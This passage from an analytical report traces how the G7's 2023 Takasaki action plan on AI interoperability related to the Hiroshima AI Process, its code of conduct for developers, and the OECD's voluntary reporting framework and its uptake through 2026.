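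Saudi Arabia is also a poor example of what the ministers wanted. It is a rich absolute monarchy, and adhering to a non-binding text is little evidence that it has strengthened democratic values. The ministers had asked countries to "adopt and implement" the principles, but the number of adherents measures only adoption.

Paragraph 5 is open to the more basic objection that a group of mostly rich countries was exporting its own rules. The ministers asked developing countries to adopt a text that the OECD Council had already approved, rather than proposing to write principles with them. They did so even though UNESCO, which has nearly worldwide membership, had its own recommendation.

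The OECD says it complements the United Nations and does not compete with it. In a submission to the UN's advisory body on AI in March 2024, the OECD described itself as a forum for expert analysis and good practice, and credited the UN with expertise in human rights law and in helping countries build skills and institutions. Its database of AI policies already covered 70 jurisdictions, including partner countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and the OECD offered to add the remaining UN members. It also cited its dialogue with the African Union and a website on AI policy that it shares with UNESCO, the World Bank and others.

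This shows that the OECD works with poorer countries, but not that they have an equal say. Member governments nominate the officials on its AI working party, and the Council decides on changes to the principles. A non-member country that adheres to the principles can contribute to the discussion but has no vote on the result. However, the principles are broad and voluntary, so governments that accept them can still write very different laws. The objection therefore applies more strongly to how the OECD makes the principles than to what they require.

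It also seems to matter less to some governments than practical help does. In 2025 and 2026 the OECD held workshops and policy roundtables with Southeast Asian countries, backed by the Japanese and British governments, including sessions in Bangkok on a toolkit for planning AI policy. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, published in November 2026, reports that participants were less concerned with defining principles than with making them work. They asked how the toolkit could help them choose priorities, coordinate ministries and take account of national conditions. This is the OECD's account of its own programme, but the questions are about carrying out policy, which the ministers had mentioned in paragraph 5 without offering help.

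## How the plan fed into the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, three weeks after their ministers had met in Takasaki. In paragraph 38 of the Hiroshima communiqué, they ordered the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process and, a few lines later, welcomed the Takasaki plan. This placement may suggest that the process grew out of the plan. The leaders reused much of the ministers' text and changed it in a few places, so comparing the two versions is a way to check.

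### What the leaders kept and changed

The passages to compare are paragraphs 43, 47 and 48 of the G7 ministers' declaration and paragraph 38 of the G7 leaders' *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023).

| Subject | Takasaki declaration, 30 April | Hiroshima communiqué, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
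| Next step on generative AI | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| How to write standards | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| Standards and law | nothing comparable | "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| What may vary between members | "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" | "approaches and policy instruments" |
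| The Takasaki plan | "endorse" | "welcome" |

The leaders took the passage on generative AI almost entirely from paragraph 47, in which the ministers planned discussions that could cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders listed the same five topics in the same order, and again assigned policy analysis to the OECD and practical projects to GPAI.

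The ministers could have met their commitment to discuss generative AI with a single video call in autumn 2023. At the Hiroshima summit, their heads of government ordered them to set up a working group and gave them a deadline.

In English, "by the end of this year" could be the deadline for starting the process or for finishing the discussions. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) contains both readings. In its provisional Japanese translation of the communiqué, the ministers have until the end of the year to create the process. In its summary of the leaders' session on 19 May, they have to report results by then, which they did.

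On standards, the leaders gave no reason for dropping "private sector-led" or for mentioning binding law. Both changes suited the EU, which was drafting a binding AI law that would rely on European standards. Asia News Network (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that at Takasaki the EU had wanted to call intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal", and that it was believed to fear that Japan and the United States would use such talks to hold back EU regulation. The EU may well have asked for the changes in Hiroshima, but that is a guess from the wording. In March 2024, the ministers again supported standards led by the private sector.

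The leaders welcomed the plan but did not endorse it, which means they approved of it as someone else's work without adopting it as their own policy. In the next paragraph of their statement, they endorsed the ministers' annex on data flows, told the ministers to "deliver substantive outcomes" and asked for a report. They gave no such instructions about the Takasaki plan, and they left out the ministers' praise for the OECD's comparison of AI frameworks.

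The G7 leaders gave more attention to interoperability than to the plan itself. They repeated the ministers' sentence on interoperability between AI governance frameworks, removing only "like-minded". The preamble also listed AI governance and interoperability among the aims they would pursue with others, alongside global health, migration and stronger partnerships with African countries.

### Whether the plan led to the process

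The best evidence for a link comes from inside the Japanese government. In the slides, Nishigata names interoperability as the G7 working group's focus, then says the ministers' discussion on AI was "escalated to the leaders", who agreed to establish the Hiroshima AI Process. On a quick reading, this makes the process seem like the next stage of the plan.

But Nishigata treats generative AI as a separate subject, which the ministers "also discussed" and summed up in paragraph 47. The leaders set up the process for that subject. A year-end overview by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), also separates the two, listing the talks on generative AI as one result of each meeting and the plan as another. In the plan itself, the ministers mentioned generative AI only in the fourth paragraph, as an example of future questions on which they intended to cooperate.

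On Monday 15 May, four days before the summit opened, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told Japanese media that the leaders would launch a Hiroshima AI Process to establish international norms for generative AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation"*. Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* also reports him saying that day that he wanted to "drive" such a process. The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the lunch, Kishida linked trustworthy AI to the new body for data flows and promised Japanese money for it. The summary does not mention the Takasaki plan or interoperability.

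The urgency came from ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million users in less than three months, according to the South China Morning Post's report on the Takasaki meeting. Italy had temporarily banned it over the collection of personal data. *Hiroshima AI Process*, the official history by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also attributes the launch of the process to the rapid development and spread of generative AI.

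The leaders would therefore probably have ordered a process on generative AI even if the ministers had never adopted the plan. The negotiations behind the plan may have helped indirectly. Asia News Network reports that, while the EU was trying to put off talks on AI rules, the ministers agreed to include the word "interoperability" at Japan's initiative. Interoperability, the plan's main idea, was a fairly safe subject for the EU because governments can discuss how their laws fit together without promising to change them. If including the word helped keep AI rules on the G7's agenda until Hiroshima, it made the process easier to accept.

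### The plan's ideas in the statements of 2023

The ministers met online on 7 September 2023 to review the first results. They said their work built on the April discussions, and in the G7 statement they renewed their commitment to "international standards and interoperable tools for trustworthy AI", which is the plan's vocabulary. However, they used the words "most immediately and urgently" only for the new risks of advanced AI systems.

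The OECD compiled a report on generative AI in July and August with input from the G7 working group. The concerns it identified across the G7 included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and safety, and the opportunities included higher productivity and better healthcare. The leaders had asked for this stocktaking, and it served as the basis for a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

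In the Takasaki plan in April, the ministers wanted to connect the rules that each country was making for itself. In the Hiroshima process, they were writing one text for developers everywhere, but they kept the Takasaki compromise on national differences by leaving countries free to act on the text's principles through law, voluntary commitments or both.

On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the finished principles and code and called on developers to commit to the code, but their statement did not mention interoperability (G7, 2023). The principles and the code have the same eleven headings, ranging from testing for risks before release to protecting personal data. The tenth is on technical standards. In September, the ministers had proposed that developers should advance "alignment with internationally recognized technical standards". In the final version, developers should advance the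 development and, "where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards".

The final wording is closer to the Takasaki texts, where the ministers had also encouraged the "development and adoption" of international standards. But at Takasaki governments promised to encourage adoption, whereas under the tenth principle a developer is supposed to adopt the standards itself and can decide when that is appropriate. The code's more detailed text also mentions interoperability, but much more narrowly than the plan does, in connection with standards that help people tell AI-generated content from human work.

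On 1 December the G7 ministers completed the package. They extended the principles to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use. They also repeated the sentence on interoperability between governance frameworks, restoring the word "like-minded". This was the third G7 text in eight months to include nearly the same sentence, and the ministers still had not attached any task to it.

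The ministers welcomed work by the plan's three partner bodies, the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, on the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a project to test ideas for countering disinformation. The partnership therefore continued, but on a subject that came from paragraph 47. They also encouraged the OECD to take account of the Hiroshima results in its work on risk management.

### How well the code fits national rules

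A common code can still help with interoperability if each country's rules fit it well enough for companies to use it as a reference. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the code with the rules and proposals of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as they stood in 2024. They found "a high degree of interoperability" between the national frameworks and the code's principles.

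Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw two ways the code could connect these frameworks. Without any legislation, companies could follow it as good practice or write it into contracts, and courts might consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. Governments could also build it into their own rules by referring to it or using its content. Japan had already done so by putting the guiding principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. In the EU, they thought this could happen through the codes of practice that the AI Act requires. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they identified only guidance and bills that might draw on the code in future.

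The practical case for compatible rules across the G7 is strongest for large developers. Most companies that build advanced AI systems are based in a G7 country, so they would avoid a good deal of duplicate work.

The finding is less impressive than it sounds, because principles this broad are easy to fit. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks, and almost any government's AI rules would include that. Developers also need to know which tests to run and what results are good enough, which the code does not specify. It describes the systems it covers only as "the most advanced AI systems", with foundation models and generative AI as examples. Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend adding a glossary and more detailed guidance on risk management, and point to work by the EU and the United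 States on 65 shared terms. Since they wrote, the Canadian bill on which they placed some hope has lapsed.

### The reporting framework

On 2 May 2024 Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, supported the process. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also records that each later G7 presidency reaffirmed the process: Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. This is good evidence that the process survived, but weaker evidence that the Takasaki plan did, because a government can support a code for developers without connecting its own rules with those of other governments.

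Interoperability has had a clearer place in the OECD's work on monitoring. In December 2023 the ministers promised to develop, in consultation with the OECD, ways of holding organisations accountable for following the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 then asked the OECD to identify suitable mechanisms, in line with the declaration the ministers adopted in Trento in March 2024. The result was a voluntary questionnaire, launched on 7 February 2025, in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

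Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, on the margins of the G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. According to the press release, one aim is to promote interoperability by aligning the questions with several risk management systems (OECD, 2026). The OECD had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The questionnaire now distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can also refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue.

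The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the code's eleven actions. Several questions combine checkboxes with space for a description, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. Readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and then see how each one carries it out.

Of 31 organisations that answered the questionnaire between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model. The ministers at Takasaki had hoped that tools would allow "comparable assessment" of AI systems. The questionnaire makes companies' accounts of their own practices easier to compare, but it does not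 test the systems.

Participation has grown slowly. In 2025 the OECD published the first batch of reports, from 19 organisations. Its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20, and the total for the year was 25. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when version 2.0 was launched, so at least 20 of them had not done so by the end of September. Those that pledged included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many small French companies and a preparatory school, but not Google or Anthropic. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September for reports to be included in its next analysis, but has extended it to 15 January 2027.

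More seriously, nobody routinely checks whether the answers are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD can remove one that has acted contrary to its report, but an outsider would probably have to discover the discrepancy first. The OECD also says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

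In June 2026 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, matched the questions in version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. This resembles the crosswalks between the American and Japanese frameworks, except that one side is now binding law. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those align with the rules strongly or partly. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly.

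Ségerie and Salter recommend the match mainly to companies that already comply with EU rules. These companies can reuse much of their evidence to answer the questionnaire and make their practices visible outside Europe. A developer that has only filled in the questionnaire would find reuse harder, because it would still have to produce the evidence EU law requires.
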